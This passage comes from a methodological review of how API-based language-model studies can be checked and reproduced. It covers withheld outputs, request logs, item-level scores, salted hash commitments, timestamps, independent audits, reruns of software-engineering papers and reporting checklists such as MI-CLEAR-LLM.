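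Publishing a transcript could also help someone misuse a model if it contains a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards or a reply with dangerous instructions. Kireyev chose not to redistribute requests that a moderation system had flagged. Bronder and Fukui, who also studied questions relevant to AI safety, could publish their transcripts with less risk because these contain an adventure game and reviews of business documents.

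Researchers who publish everything can also be careless about provider terms. Fukui claims in a single sentence that the terms of "all five providers" allow researchers to disclose outputs, but cites no document or date, and the study's ten systems came from six developers.

Ariel and Laban give each of eight companies a line or two but cite no clauses. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they cite usage policies rather than the contracts that contain the ownership clauses. They were probably right that they could publish the replies, but a reader would have to find the relevant terms to confirm it.

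They also state that no third party restricts the data, and propose that others train a judge model on the scored replies. Doing so could conflict with OpenAI's no-compete clause, and a notice like Bronder's would have warned readers of this.

Bronder and Kutomanov both document the terms properly. Bronder names each document and gives the date of the review, and Kutomanov cites the clause numbers for OpenAI and NVIDIA. This detail affected what Kutomanov released, because a general statement that providers allow publication would have left out the ban in NVIDIA's trial terms.

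## How to check a study whose outputs are withheld

Researchers who cannot publish a model's replies can still let others check parts of the study. They can release material that reveals almost nothing about the text, such as a log of requests or a count of disagreements, or they can let a few trusted people read everything.

### What totals leave open

Suppose a study puts the same 500 questions to models A and B and reports only that A answered 350 correctly and B 370. Whether B's lead could be chance depends on how often the models disagreed. McNemar's test, a paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If only A was right on b questions and only B on c questions, then

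z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | 80 disagreements | 280 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 30 | 130 |
| Only B right | 50 | 150 |
| Both right | 320 | 220 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 |
| z | 2.24 | 1.20 |
| p-value | 0.025 | 0.23 |

The published accuracies are 70% and 74% in both cases, but only the data with 80 disagreements support the claim that B is better. These accuracies are consistent with anywhere from 20 to 280 disagreements. A reader who resorts to an unpaired test gets a z of 1.41 in both cases, which is not significant.

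The researcher can settle the question by publishing b and c, which reveal no text. In *norregel*, the benchmark behind the study of Norwegian statutes, Nicolaysen (2026) does this for models reached through an API. On 189 questions asked in both written forms of Norwegian, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right only in Bokmål on 9 and only in Nynorsk on 3. Readers can recompute the reported p-value of 0.073 from those two counts.

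### Code and a full request log

A request log has one line for each request, with the time, the settings, any error or retry, and the details the API returned besides the text. It does not need to include the questions or replies.

A checker compares the log with the paper. The contract-law study should have 200 successful requests to one model. If the log has 600, the researcher may have run the test three times and reported the best score. The checker can also find replies cut off at the length limit, an alias that moved to a new model partway through, or a setting that the paper misreports. A matching log is weak evidence against fraud, because a dishonest researcher can delete or invent lines.

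In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues designed such a log and tested which parts of it matter. They removed each group of fields in turn and noted which of ten audit questions could no longer be answered. Removing the hashes (short codes computed from the files) had the largest effect, leaving six questions unanswerable, although hashes took up only a tenth of the record. An average record needed about 4 kilobytes, more than half of it for prompts and replies. A complete log of 2,000 requests would therefore take about 8 megabytes, and a version without prompts and replies less than half that.

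The theory-to-program study, *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, kept a more detailed receipt for each of its 320 requests. After each reply arrived, the study's script used the reply's identifier to fetch it again from OpenAI, then fetched OpenAI's record of the input. Each receipt holds the identifier, hashes of the files and the results of comparing the fetched copies with the originals. These checks can reveal whether a script altered a prompt before sending it or a reply changed in storage. Outsiders still have to trust the researcher, who made the original request and both fetches from a private account. The paper acknowledges that nobody can independently prove how many times OpenAI ran each request.

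Published code lets readers test the scoring on invented answers. Before running any model, Nicolaysen tried norregel's scorer on 49 awkward answer formats and 800 synthetic answers, and it classified all of them as expected. In the first run, however, it labelled 94.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers uninterpretable. That label covers both refusals and answers in the wrong format, so readers need the answers themselves, or at least separate labels, to tell the two apart.

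### Item-level scores

An item-level file has a row for each question in each run, with an anonymous question number, the model and the score. It should also mark related questions, such as those about the same contract. A checker can then recompute the averages, standard errors and paired tests, and compare a later run with the original run, question by question. They can also find missing or duplicated questions, arithmetic mistakes and tests that wrongly treat related questions as independent. Someone could still invent a consistent file, though that is harder than inventing a total.

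*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that studies should release item-level data by default, along with the questions and replies where law and ethics allow. Its OpenEval archive holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Missing item-level data also limits later research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, had to use average scores because many of them have no item-level data.

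Researchers should deposit a file with the data for each question when they publish. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, compares people and models on 60 questions. The team lost the file for that comparison before release and cannot recover it, so nobody can recheck the comparison.

Item-level scores also reflect any mistake or debatable choice in the scoring. In norregel's second run, Nicolaysen tested whether models give outdated figures more often for rules that changed after their training data ended. The share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for those rules. But those rules also had more past values on record, so a wrong guess was more likely to match one. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent value that differed from the current one as outdated, the gap fell to 3.9 points and was no longer significant. Readers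 could not have discovered that the gap depended on the scoring from a single column of scores. A researcher who withholds the replies should publish each reply's score under every plausible scoring rule, such as a strict one and a lenient one.

### Sufficient statistics

Sufficient statistics are totals that hold everything a particular calculation needs. For McNemar's test, they are b and c, the number of items that only the first model got right and the number that only the second got right. A checker puts them into the published formula and compares the result with the one in the paper, which catches arithmetic errors, miscopied numbers and the wrong choice of test.

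Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predicted how often a model will succeed on a new benchmark. Their prediction is

p = (2m + s) / (2 + n)

where m is an estimate from earlier benchmarks and s is the number of successes in n observed answers. Only counts enter the formula, so the text of the replies would add nothing. The team condensed about 17.7 million public responses into 11,251 records of counts. With these and the code, a reader can rebuild the fitted estimates byte for byte and replay all 632 test sequences. The team's best score came from an online competition, and since the release does not include the original scoring log, readers have to take that score on trust.

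Totals also suit studies with confidential inputs. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) withholds restricted clinical text but provides unrounded totals from which readers can reproduce its tables. But readers can use totals only for the analysis the researcher chose them for.

### Hashes of each output

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, a single changed letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. To use hashes for withheld replies, a researcher takes these steps:

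1. Save each reply exactly as it arrived.
2. Generate a separate random string, called a salt, for each reply and put it in front of the text.
3. Compute the hash of the salt and reply together.
4. Publish the list of hashes with a public timestamp, ideally before scoring.
5. Keep the replies and salts. When a checker later receives a reply and its salt, they recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

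The salt matters because many replies are short. If the contract-law answers are "void", "valid" or "binding", anyone can hash those three words and compare the results with a list of unsalted hashes, revealing all 200 answers almost instantly. A random 16-byte salt prevents this because it has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Cryptographers call such a published code a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives two requirements for a commitment: it must reveal nothing about the message (hiding), and nobody can feasibly open it to a different message later (binding). An unsalted hash of "void" meets only the second requirement.

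Separate salts let the researcher reveal one reply and keep the rest secret. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, gave each position on two lists of forecasts its own 16-byte salt and hash. Those lists will stay sealed for several years. For long lists, a Merkle tree combines all the hashes into one. The researcher can later prove that a single entry belongs to the tree without showing the others, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains.

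After the researcher has published the hashes and scores, a checker can spot-check the scores by picking 20 of the 200 contract-law replies at random and asking to see them. If the researcher scored 20 of the 200 wrongly, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one error. If only two were scored wrongly, the chance is 19%. The checker must choose the replies, because a researcher could pick ones known to be scored correctly.

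Nicolaysen used a hash chain for the withheld answers in the statutes study. Each hash in a chain covers a new block of answers and the previous hash, so changing, removing or inserting a block changes every later hash. Each block held the answers to at most 60 questions. Nicolaysen published the final hash for each of the four models, with a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain. An auditor who receives the answers can confirm that the answers and their order match the published hashes. Each chain existed only in temporary storage until its model finished and Nicolaysen had the chain copied. Nicolaysen reports that the copies are identical to the chains used in the analysis, but outsiders cannot check what happened before the timestamp.

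A hash doesn't show that a reply came from the model or that the researcher scored it correctly. Someone could write 200 replies by hand and hash those. A hash of the final file also doesn't reveal earlier runs that the researcher threw away. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how protected hardware can prove a reply's origin by signing a statement that ties the output to a particular model, prompt and input. For a closed-weight model, the provider would have to offer this. It would be simpler for the provider to sign the replies itself, but readers would then have to trust the provider.

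### What a timestamp proves

OpenTimestamps, a free service, records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, which is impractical to rewrite. A timestamping authority can instead sign the hash and the time. Either method shows that the file existed by a certain time, but *TimeMark* (2026) points out that neither shows when the model generated the text.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used Bitcoin timestamps to show that each plan came before its results. For three steps, the Bitcoin block appeared 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is the study's own logs. Waiting for the block before starting each step would have avoided this.

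A public archive can also show when a plan was published. Nicolaysen published the plan for norregel's second run on the research archive Zenodo 79 seconds before the first pilot began, although the pilot's start time comes from Nicolaysen's own log. For the first run, Nicolaysen recorded the list of models only on a private computer and later changed two entries, one of them after discarding a run with 109 answers. Nicolaysen discloses these changes, but readers could not have found them from the public archive alone.

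A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. The theory-to-program study also set an earliest date for its requests. It sealed its plan on 4 August 2026, then used a random number that NIST published on 7 August to assign the prompt formats and generate identifiers for the prompts. Nobody could have known those identifiers before NIST published the number, so the real prompts must have been written after the plan was sealed. Anyone can recompute the assignment from the sealed plan and NIST's number.

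### Access on request

The researcher can keep the complete replies, answer key and scores private, and share them only with people who meet stated conditions. A checker can then read the replies, score them again and look for patterns the researcher missed. This catches parsing mistakes, wrong answers in the key and misleading descriptions of the data. It may also expose invented replies, for example if they mention events that happened after the replies' claimed date.

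A promise to share outputs on request works only if the researcher is willing to answer and able to keep the files. An archive that controls access is safer than an email address. The terms of access also matter, because a confidentiality agreement could prevent a checker from reporting an error they find.

Published hashes do little to verify a study when few people can get the files. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) claims 100% accuracy and publishes the hashes of 41 result files, but the files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement. It also omits the method, architecture and configuration. Anyone who receives the files could use the hashes to confirm that no file has changed since publication, but the hashes give other readers no reason to believe the accuracy figure.

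### An independent auditor

An auditor receives everything, including the withheld outputs, and publishes a signed account of the checks. The auditor can rerun the scoring, resend some requests while the model is still available, and watch the researcher fetch any replies the provider still stores. This last check is better evidence than any hash that the replies were not invented.

*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), a paper about financial trading, describes an audit system with several auditors. They form a committee that shares the keys to an encrypted model. When someone disputes a result, the committee reruns the model and signs its finding. A journal could store withheld replies in the same way, though readers would have to trust the committee.

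An outside reader can find errors that recalculating the results would not reveal. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compared the security of cloud configuration files written by language models and by people. The first version described the prompts as asking only for a function. Lokesh Chauhan, who had no connection to the project, reproduced the numbers from the released files but noticed that most prompts also specified how secure the result should be. Shaw later counted 52 prompts out of 100 that requested something insecure and 33 that requested something protective. The models' files still had more security problems than people's, but the study could no longer show how models behave when prompts don't mention security.

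Shaw notes that the tables contained no mistake, so releasing only the tables would have left the error in place indefinitely. If a study's prompts are withheld, only an auditor or someone else with access could find such an error. A useful audit therefore involves both rerunning the script and checking the paper's description of the data against the data itself.

Some researchers use language models as auditors because hiring people is expensive. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* used ChatGPT and Gemini to review some of Claude's classifications, although the original plan was for a lawyer to do it. Both models could see Claude's classifications, which made their review less independent. The paper calls the lack of human review its main limitation and publishes the full readings so others can check them.

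### A parallel run on an open-weight model

A researcher can also run the same experiment on an open-weight model and publish its replies, if the licence and the questions allow it. The release should include the exact version of the weights, the message template, the software versions and the settings. A checker can then download the model, rerun the whole process and see how the code handles real text. This can expose a faulty prompt, a parser that misreads answers or a missing file. It cannot confirm the closed model's score, and a dishonest researcher could run the open model properly and invent the closed model's results.

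If the questions are secret, the researcher can write a small public set in the same style, and should run both sets with the same settings wherever possible. Nicolaysen tested Gemma 4 through Google's API with reasoning on, and 349 of 916 answers came back empty because they reached the token limit. The later run on a rented GPU had reasoning off and a much lower token limit, so Nicolaysen does not treat it as a replication or interpret the differences.

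### Stored responses and log formats

A response cache lets the analysis run without new API calls. Before sending a request, the program hashes the model name, messages, settings and run number, and uses the reply saved under that hash if there is one. Without the run number, repeated runs would all return the same saved reply, and the results would appear to have no variation. In a published package, a missing reply should cause an error, because otherwise the program might query a newer model without the user noticing.

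*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested open models and released every raw response. Its scripts regenerate the reported results from these responses with fixed seeds. Rastogi found eight defects by checking the scoring rules against the stored responses. The worst was a parser error. In 17.1% of the responses where the choice was clear enough to judge, the parser recorded the option the model had just rejected. With this error, the paper would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

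A team that must withhold text can keep a private cache of the full replies and release a public version with only the parsed answers or scores. The same analysis code runs on both, so an auditor can start from the full replies and other readers can start from the public version.

A shared format makes these files easier to reuse. Inspect AI, HELM and lm-eval-harness, three widely used evaluation programs, save their results in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared one, with converters for all three. One file records who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings and the scores. A separate, optional file can hold prompts, replies and item-level scores, so a researcher can publish the summary without the prompts and replies. Unknown settings are marked as missing rather than filled in with defaults.

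Different evaluation programs can give the same model very different scores. This is why published scores for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, include 63.7 and 48.8. OpenEval's format is organised around individual questions and keeps the original question separate from the text the model received.

### A minimum release package

If the contract-law researcher had to withhold the questions and replies, this package would still let others check much of the study:

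| Release | Contents | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code and examples | All scripts, the general instructions, and a dozen invented questions with real replies | Whether the prompts and scoring work as described |
| Request log | One line per request, including failures and discarded runs, without text | Number of runs, model, dates, settings and cut-off replies |
| Item-level scores | 200 anonymous rows per run, grouped by contract, under a strict and a lenient rule | Averages, standard errors and paired tests |
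| Salted hashes | One for each reply and one for the answer key, with a timestamp from before scoring | Whether anyone changed the files later |
| Open-weight run | Replies to the invented questions from a model with a fixed version | Whether the whole process runs from start to finish |
| Access terms | A named archive, who may apply, for how long, and the right to publish errors | Whether the replies support the scores |

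The hash of the answer key stops the researcher from changing a "correct" answer without detection after seeing the replies. If even anonymous item-level scores would reveal too much, the researcher should publish the disagreement counts for every pair of models. The researcher should also state in the paper that the public files cannot prove the replies came from the model.

The item-level scores should come first if time is short, because they take little work to export and reveal no text.

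## Audits of published studies and the reporting rules of journals and conferences

Many published API studies would be hard to repeat even if the model were still available, because the paper or its code leaves out something a second team needs. One team has rerun published experiments to measure this, and others have read hundreds of papers to see which details the papers report. Journals and conferences now use badges and checklists to encourage better reporting, but there is little evidence yet that these make studies easier to repeat.

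### Five experiments run again

Angermeir and colleagues searched the 425 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and found 78 with language-model experiments. They added seven papers from the 2024 Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE), where they chose only papers with a badge for their code and data. Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and five of the 18 could be run.

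The team put each study's software in a container, which fixes the versions of the programs the software needs. They repaired code where the documentation showed what was missing, and repeated each experiment up to 30 times or until it had cost $500. From the repeated scores, they estimated a range that should contain 95% of single runs. They used a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observed runs random weights 10,000 times and averages the resulting percentiles. They judged a published score likely to be reproducible if it fell inside this range.

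None of the five studies could be fully reproduced. Two were partly reproducible and three were not. The table gives one score from each.

| Task | Published score | 95% range in the reruns | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs (Pan and colleagues) | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising Java code | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns from a description | 11.8% | 7.5–9.2% | Not reproduced |
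| Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing Hadoop logs (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate programs between programming languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the translations from Python and Go 15 times, at about $30 a run. The best Python rerun translated 56% of the programs successfully, compared with the published 79.9%. For Go, the reruns succeeded on 50.1–54.5%, compared with the published 85.5%.

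Chance variation between runs cannot explain gaps this large, but the reruns don't reveal the cause. Pan and colleagues had not named a version of GPT-4, so the auditors chose `gpt-4-0613`. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. A different model, a difference in that software or a mistake in the original study could each have lowered the score. If the original translations survive, testing them in the rebuilt software would at least show whether the software lowered the score.

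The results of Xiao and colleagues were much more reproducible. Their tool uses a language model to turn computer logs into structured records, and the auditors rechecked 32 scores from 16 sets of logs. Of these, 25 fell inside the range and the other seven were fairly close. The largest reported gap was on Mac logs, where the published score was 0.857 and the lowest of 30 reruns was 0.912. Xiao and colleagues had also fixed the exact version of the model.

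No study fully reproduced, but full reproduction is a demanding standard. Even if nothing has changed, about one published score in 20 will fall outside a 95% range by chance. With 32 independent scores, the probability that all of them fall inside is only about 19%. Chance does not explain the failures, however. In the study of search patterns, 21 of 26 scores fell outside the range, where chance alone would put only one or two.

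A wide range, on the other hand, makes it easier for a study to pass an audit. About two thirds of the scores in the security study fell inside their ranges. But the precision of one configuration varied between 50% and 82% over 30 runs, so almost any plausible published figure would have fit. The auditors advise treating this result with caution.

For the code summaries, the study's conclusion changed as well as its scores. The original researchers had proposed a way of adding information to the prompt and reported that it improved the summaries. In the reruns, the method still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP code worse than the baseline. The auditors suspect that their reruns used a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that needs different prompts.

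The main limit of the audit is that the auditors often had to guess the model version. According to their text, three of the five studies did not specify one, although their summary table lists a fixed version for one of the three. The paper on search patterns named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the auditors ran `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. The failures therefore show that a second team could not get the published results from the published material, but not that the original results were wrong or that OpenAI had altered a fixed snapshot.

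### Why most studies could not be run

Most of the 85 papers failed before anyone sent an API request. For 35 of them, the researchers had released no code or data, and for another 15 the release was too incomplete to repair. Eight papers did not name a model and referred only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM". The five reruns cost about $590 in total, so money was not the main obstacle.

The auditors also recorded the problems they met in the 18 papers that had looked ready to run. Some papers had several.

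| Problem | Papers affected, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing files or scripts | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of software libraries | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Another outside service that had closed | 1 |

Missing, faulty or unusable code affected 11 of the 18 papers, and retired models affected five. The auditors managed to run two of those five studies in part. The other three each had at least one other problem, so no study failed only because OpenAI had retired its model.

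That balance will probably shift as the papers age. The auditors worked soon after publication, when many of the models were still available. Researchers can replace a missing script years later, but not a closed-weight model that has been withdrawn. Most of the code-summary study used `code-davinci-002`, which had already been withdrawn, so the auditors could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

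They also did not ask the original researchers for help, because they wanted to test whether the published material was enough. This was reasonable, but an email might have recovered some of the missing files. The count of five therefore includes only studies an outsider could run unaided.

Researchers can also audit their own work without running anything again. Sarkar re-examined seven claims and assumptions in his study of prompt structure and found only one still strongly supported. He found every failure in data he already had. He now recommends, among other things, that anyone who publishes a ranking of models also report how stable it is.

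### What a badge shows

ACM awards several badges for research artefacts. "Artifacts Available" means the material is in a permanent archive. "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" means reviewers found it complete, working and documented well enough for others to build on.

About a year after the 2024 conferences, Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with the "reusable" badge did not meet its requirements. They count 16 papers with the badge, although their breakdown by conference adds up to 15. Of the eight that fell short, four had incomplete artefacts, three had artefacts that did not work and one had inadequate instructions. One of the three papers with only the "available" badge had an expired repository.

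The auditors could not tell whether the reviewers had missed these problems or the software had stopped working later, because ACM does not prescribe a review process and conferences do not publish their evaluations. In a preliminary check, most of the artefacts had not changed since the conferences. But an unchanged artefact can still fail if a library or model it relies on has changed.

A larger audit found a similar weakness. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, together with any code and data. They did not rerun the experiments but labelled each paper with the kinds of problem they found. Their counts for 2025 allow a comparison between papers with and without a badge:

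| Problem in 2025 papers | With a badge (34 papers) | Without a badge (135 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 18% | 46% |
| Missing or incomplete code | 21% | 34% |
| Poorly specified software environment | 12% | 24% |
| Missing version numbers | 50% | 39% |

Only the difference in access and licences is clearly larger than chance would produce in groups of this size. A badge does not indicate that a paper gives its version numbers. This is a serious gap for API studies, because a provider can point an alias to another model after a reviewer has tested the code.

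Angermeir and colleagues want conferences to require the release of artefacts wherever possible, with exceptions for cases such as sensitive data. They would also require a complete list of software components, and they suggest automatic checks to reduce reviewers' work.

### What papers leave out

Only 13.3% of the papers that Siddiq and colleagues examined had none of the problems they looked for. The most common problems were restricted access or unclear licences (35.9%), missing or incomplete code (35.5%) and missing version numbers (32.2%). Of 477 links to code or data, 19 were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unusable material.

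These rates depend heavily on the definitions. Reliance on a proprietary model or tool counts as an access problem, so even a carefully documented study of GPT-4 could be counted as having one. Other rates look too low. For example, the "model" category is supposed to include missing prompts but covers only 59 papers, although 199 papers did not give their exact prompts, according to the audit.

The share of papers with missing version numbers rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025, while the share with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. Some of the change may reflect different sources, since the earlier papers came from a wide range of journals, conferences and preprints, and the later ones mostly from three leading conferences.

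Two audits from medicine examined more closely how researchers had used the models. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covers 159 studies from journals in the top tenth of their specialty. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers 246 radiology studies. The table compares their results with those of Angermeir and colleagues.

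| Detail reported | Software engineering (85 papers) | Leading medical journals (159 papers) | Radiology (246 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 8 of the 18 packages examined | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Date of the queries | Not counted | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Prompts | 58.8% | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Temperature or other handling of randomness | 34.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Number of attempts per question | Not counted | 15.7% | 22.8% |

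The two medical figures for model version differ so much that the auditors probably counted different things. Ko and colleagues may have accepted a name such as "GPT-4", while Suh and colleagues counted only studies that gave the exact version. Their figure of 27.6% is therefore more useful to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment.

The low share of studies reporting the number of attempts matters just as much, because without that number a reader can't tell whether a score describes one run, an average or the best of several answers. Only 51 of the radiology studies reported repeating their queries, and 28 of those analysed how well the answers agreed.

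Evertz and colleagues audited 72 security and software-engineering papers for flaws in the methods as well as gaps in the reporting, according to a summary by Baltes and colleagues. Every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the auditors found.

### What the reporting rules ask for

The most detailed rules for software engineering research are the guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers who last revised them in June 2026. The eight guidelines cover the role of the model, its version and configuration, the prompts and surrounding software, records of the sessions, benchmarks and statistics, a comparison with an open model, checks against human judgement, and limitations. Each guideline lists what researchers must do and what they should do, and which of these applies to a given step depends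 on the type of study.

In medicine, the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist applies to studies of model accuracy. The first version, from 2024, mainly covered chatbots used through a web page. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extended it to APIs and to models that researchers run themselves. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Detail | Baltes and colleagues | MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 version |
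|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version, configuration and any customisation | Name, developer and version, ideally the exact snapshot |
| Date | Date of the experiment | Date of access and of the queries, for proprietary models |
| Settings | Part of the configuration | Temperature and other settings that affect randomness |
| Repeated runs | Inferential statistics where they apply | Number of attempts, how the researcher combined the answers, and how well they agreed |
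| Prompts | Full disclosure, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality | Full text of representative prompts, ready to copy; all prompts if feasible |
| Raw outputs | Session traces, meaning logs of the interactions and of the running system | No item |

The difference in the last row matters most to anyone who wants to check a published score. A medical study could meet every item in MI-CLEAR-LLM without releasing any of the model's replies, and a second team could not then recompute its accuracy. Adding an item on releasing the replies, or at least the score for each one, would close this gap.

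Neither set of rules gives researchers clear guidance when a provider's terms forbid publication. MI-CLEAR-LLM does not call for releasing the replies, so it needs no exception. Baltes and colleagues' exceptions for prompts do not mention provider terms, although a researcher might argue that such terms fall under confidentiality. A researcher in Kutomanov's position, with replies covered by NVIDIA's trial terms, would do best to cite the clause and release everything else.

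*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a broader medical guideline. It extends an earlier standard for medical prediction models and covers a paper from its title to its conclusions. Wolfrath and colleagues cite it for the need to report the exact model, version, access date and prompts. Suh and colleagues combined it with MI-CLEAR-LLM to choose which details to look for in radiology papers. In February 2026, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen published another consensus checklist for medical research, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

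Computer-science conferences have general rules for reporting experiments. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed the policies of 28 publication venues and found that leading software-engineering conferences, such as ICSE, have reviewers who examine the code and award badges, but no reporting checklist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist but no such code review or badges. Authors have had to complete the checklist since 2019, and the conference expanded it in 2021 to cover ethics and social impact.

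The NeurIPS checklist covers the experimental setup, statistical reporting, and access to code and data. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) uses a Responsible NLP Checklist, requires a limitations section and expects a statement on the availability of artefacts. The checklist questions apply to API studies, but researchers can easily answer a general question about the setup without giving the snapshot name, the date of the requests or the settings the provider chose. A specific question about each of these details would be harder to overlook.

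Wolfrath and colleagues propose rules that would be easier to enforce. They want journals to require an exact version string, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, just as clinical studies must report the lot number of a drug. They also suggest that publishers add separate fields for the model version and the query date. Editors could then spot an empty field, and later researchers could search for every paper that used a retired model.

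### Whether the rules have changed anything

Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that checklists at machine-learning conferences led more researchers to share their code. Suh and colleagues made the only direct comparison of studies published before and after the newer rules on language models. They divided their 246 radiology studies at 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online.

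Reporting did not improve. The share of studies that gave an exact model version was 26.6% before and 28.7% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, partly because more of the later studies gave only a few example prompts. This was the only change that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, cites this as a sign that voluntary checklists are not enough and that journals may need to make them compulsory. That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The later group includes only studies published by the end of 2024, and MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared only in September of that year. Many of the researchers must have finished their experiments before either checklist existed, and they could not go back and record the dates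 of their queries.

The 159 studies that Ko and colleagues read all came out before MI-CLEAR-LLM, so the figures are a useful baseline but don't measure compliance with the checklist. One radiologist, Chong Hyun Suh, co-wrote the checklist and both medical audits. An independent audit of papers submitted in 2026, comparing journals that require a checklist with journals that only recommend one, would be a much better test of compliance.

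### Rules about settings that no longer exist

Reporting rules written for older models can cover settings that researchers no longer choose. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, researchers should report the temperature, and in 2025 Park and colleagues described control over settings such as temperature as an advantage of APIs over chatbots. That was generally true then, but customers can no longer set the temperature for the newest Claude and Gemini models.

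The rule is still useful if authors report what happened. *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a study of whether language models can check one another's work, lists the settings for every model it used. It gives "provider default" for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and notes that one model rejects the temperature setting and the other does not accept it through the channel used. A team repeating the study can see that the researchers didn't leave out a temperature value by mistake.

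MI-CLEAR-LLM lets authors mark an item as not applicable, but that would be wrong for temperature when a study used the provider's default, because the model still samples its replies at some temperature. An audit that accepts only a number would wrongly count "provider default" as missing information.

The checklist also has no separate item for how much reasoning a model does before it answers, which may be the most important of the newer settings. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* tested several models and left most settings at their defaults. However, it set GPT-5.1's reasoning effort to medium because that model, unlike OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, does no reasoning by default. A second team that followed only the items on the checklist could have tested the same snapshot with reasoning turned off.

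The same study also shows that even an exact version string may not include a date. It identifies GPT-5.1 as `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`, but its most specific name for Gemini 3 Pro is `gemini-3-pro-preview`. Authors can report only the names that providers offer. When a name has no date, the date of the queries is the best evidence of which model answered them.

### Whether researchers should use closed models at all

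Some researchers think better reporting is not enough, because it cannot give a second team access to a closed-weight model. The political scientist Arthur Spirling has argued that researchers should prefer open models, whose versions they can save and use again. The natural language processing researcher Anna Rogers, as well as the sociologist Étienne Ollion and his colleagues, have argued that researchers should use open models or explicitly justify using a closed one.

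Spirling, Christopher Barrie and Alexis Palmer set out the argument as two questions, which Timoneda and Vallejo Vera summarise. The first is whether someone else can regenerate the result exactly. The second is whether, if they can't, the result still holds without access to one particular tool. Paid online workers who label texts fail the first test because nobody can hire the same people in the same state of mind again, but they pass the second because a different group of workers should give similar labels on average. Commercial language models fail both tests because their outputs vary, their provider can withdraw them, and other models may give different labels.

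Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of this but think the comparison with people was unequal. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared several language models with a single pool of workers, and a single pool will vary less. A fair test would also use several groups of people, such as new research assistants each month. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also point out that human labels are far from perfect. An audit of ten widely used test sets found that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

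These objections weaken the claim that language models are less reliable than people, but they do not justify using closed models. A researcher can store an open model and rerun it whether or not people are more consistent. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept this and recommend combining several open-weight models for measurement.

The strongest reason to use a closed model is that the model is the subject of the study. Millions of people use ChatGPT and Claude, and an experiment on an open model cannot show whether those products give bad medical advice. A rule against closed models would leave their providers as the main source of evidence about them. Such a study is still worth doing even though another team would have difficulty reproducing it, and that difficulty is a reason to release the outputs and collect enough runs.

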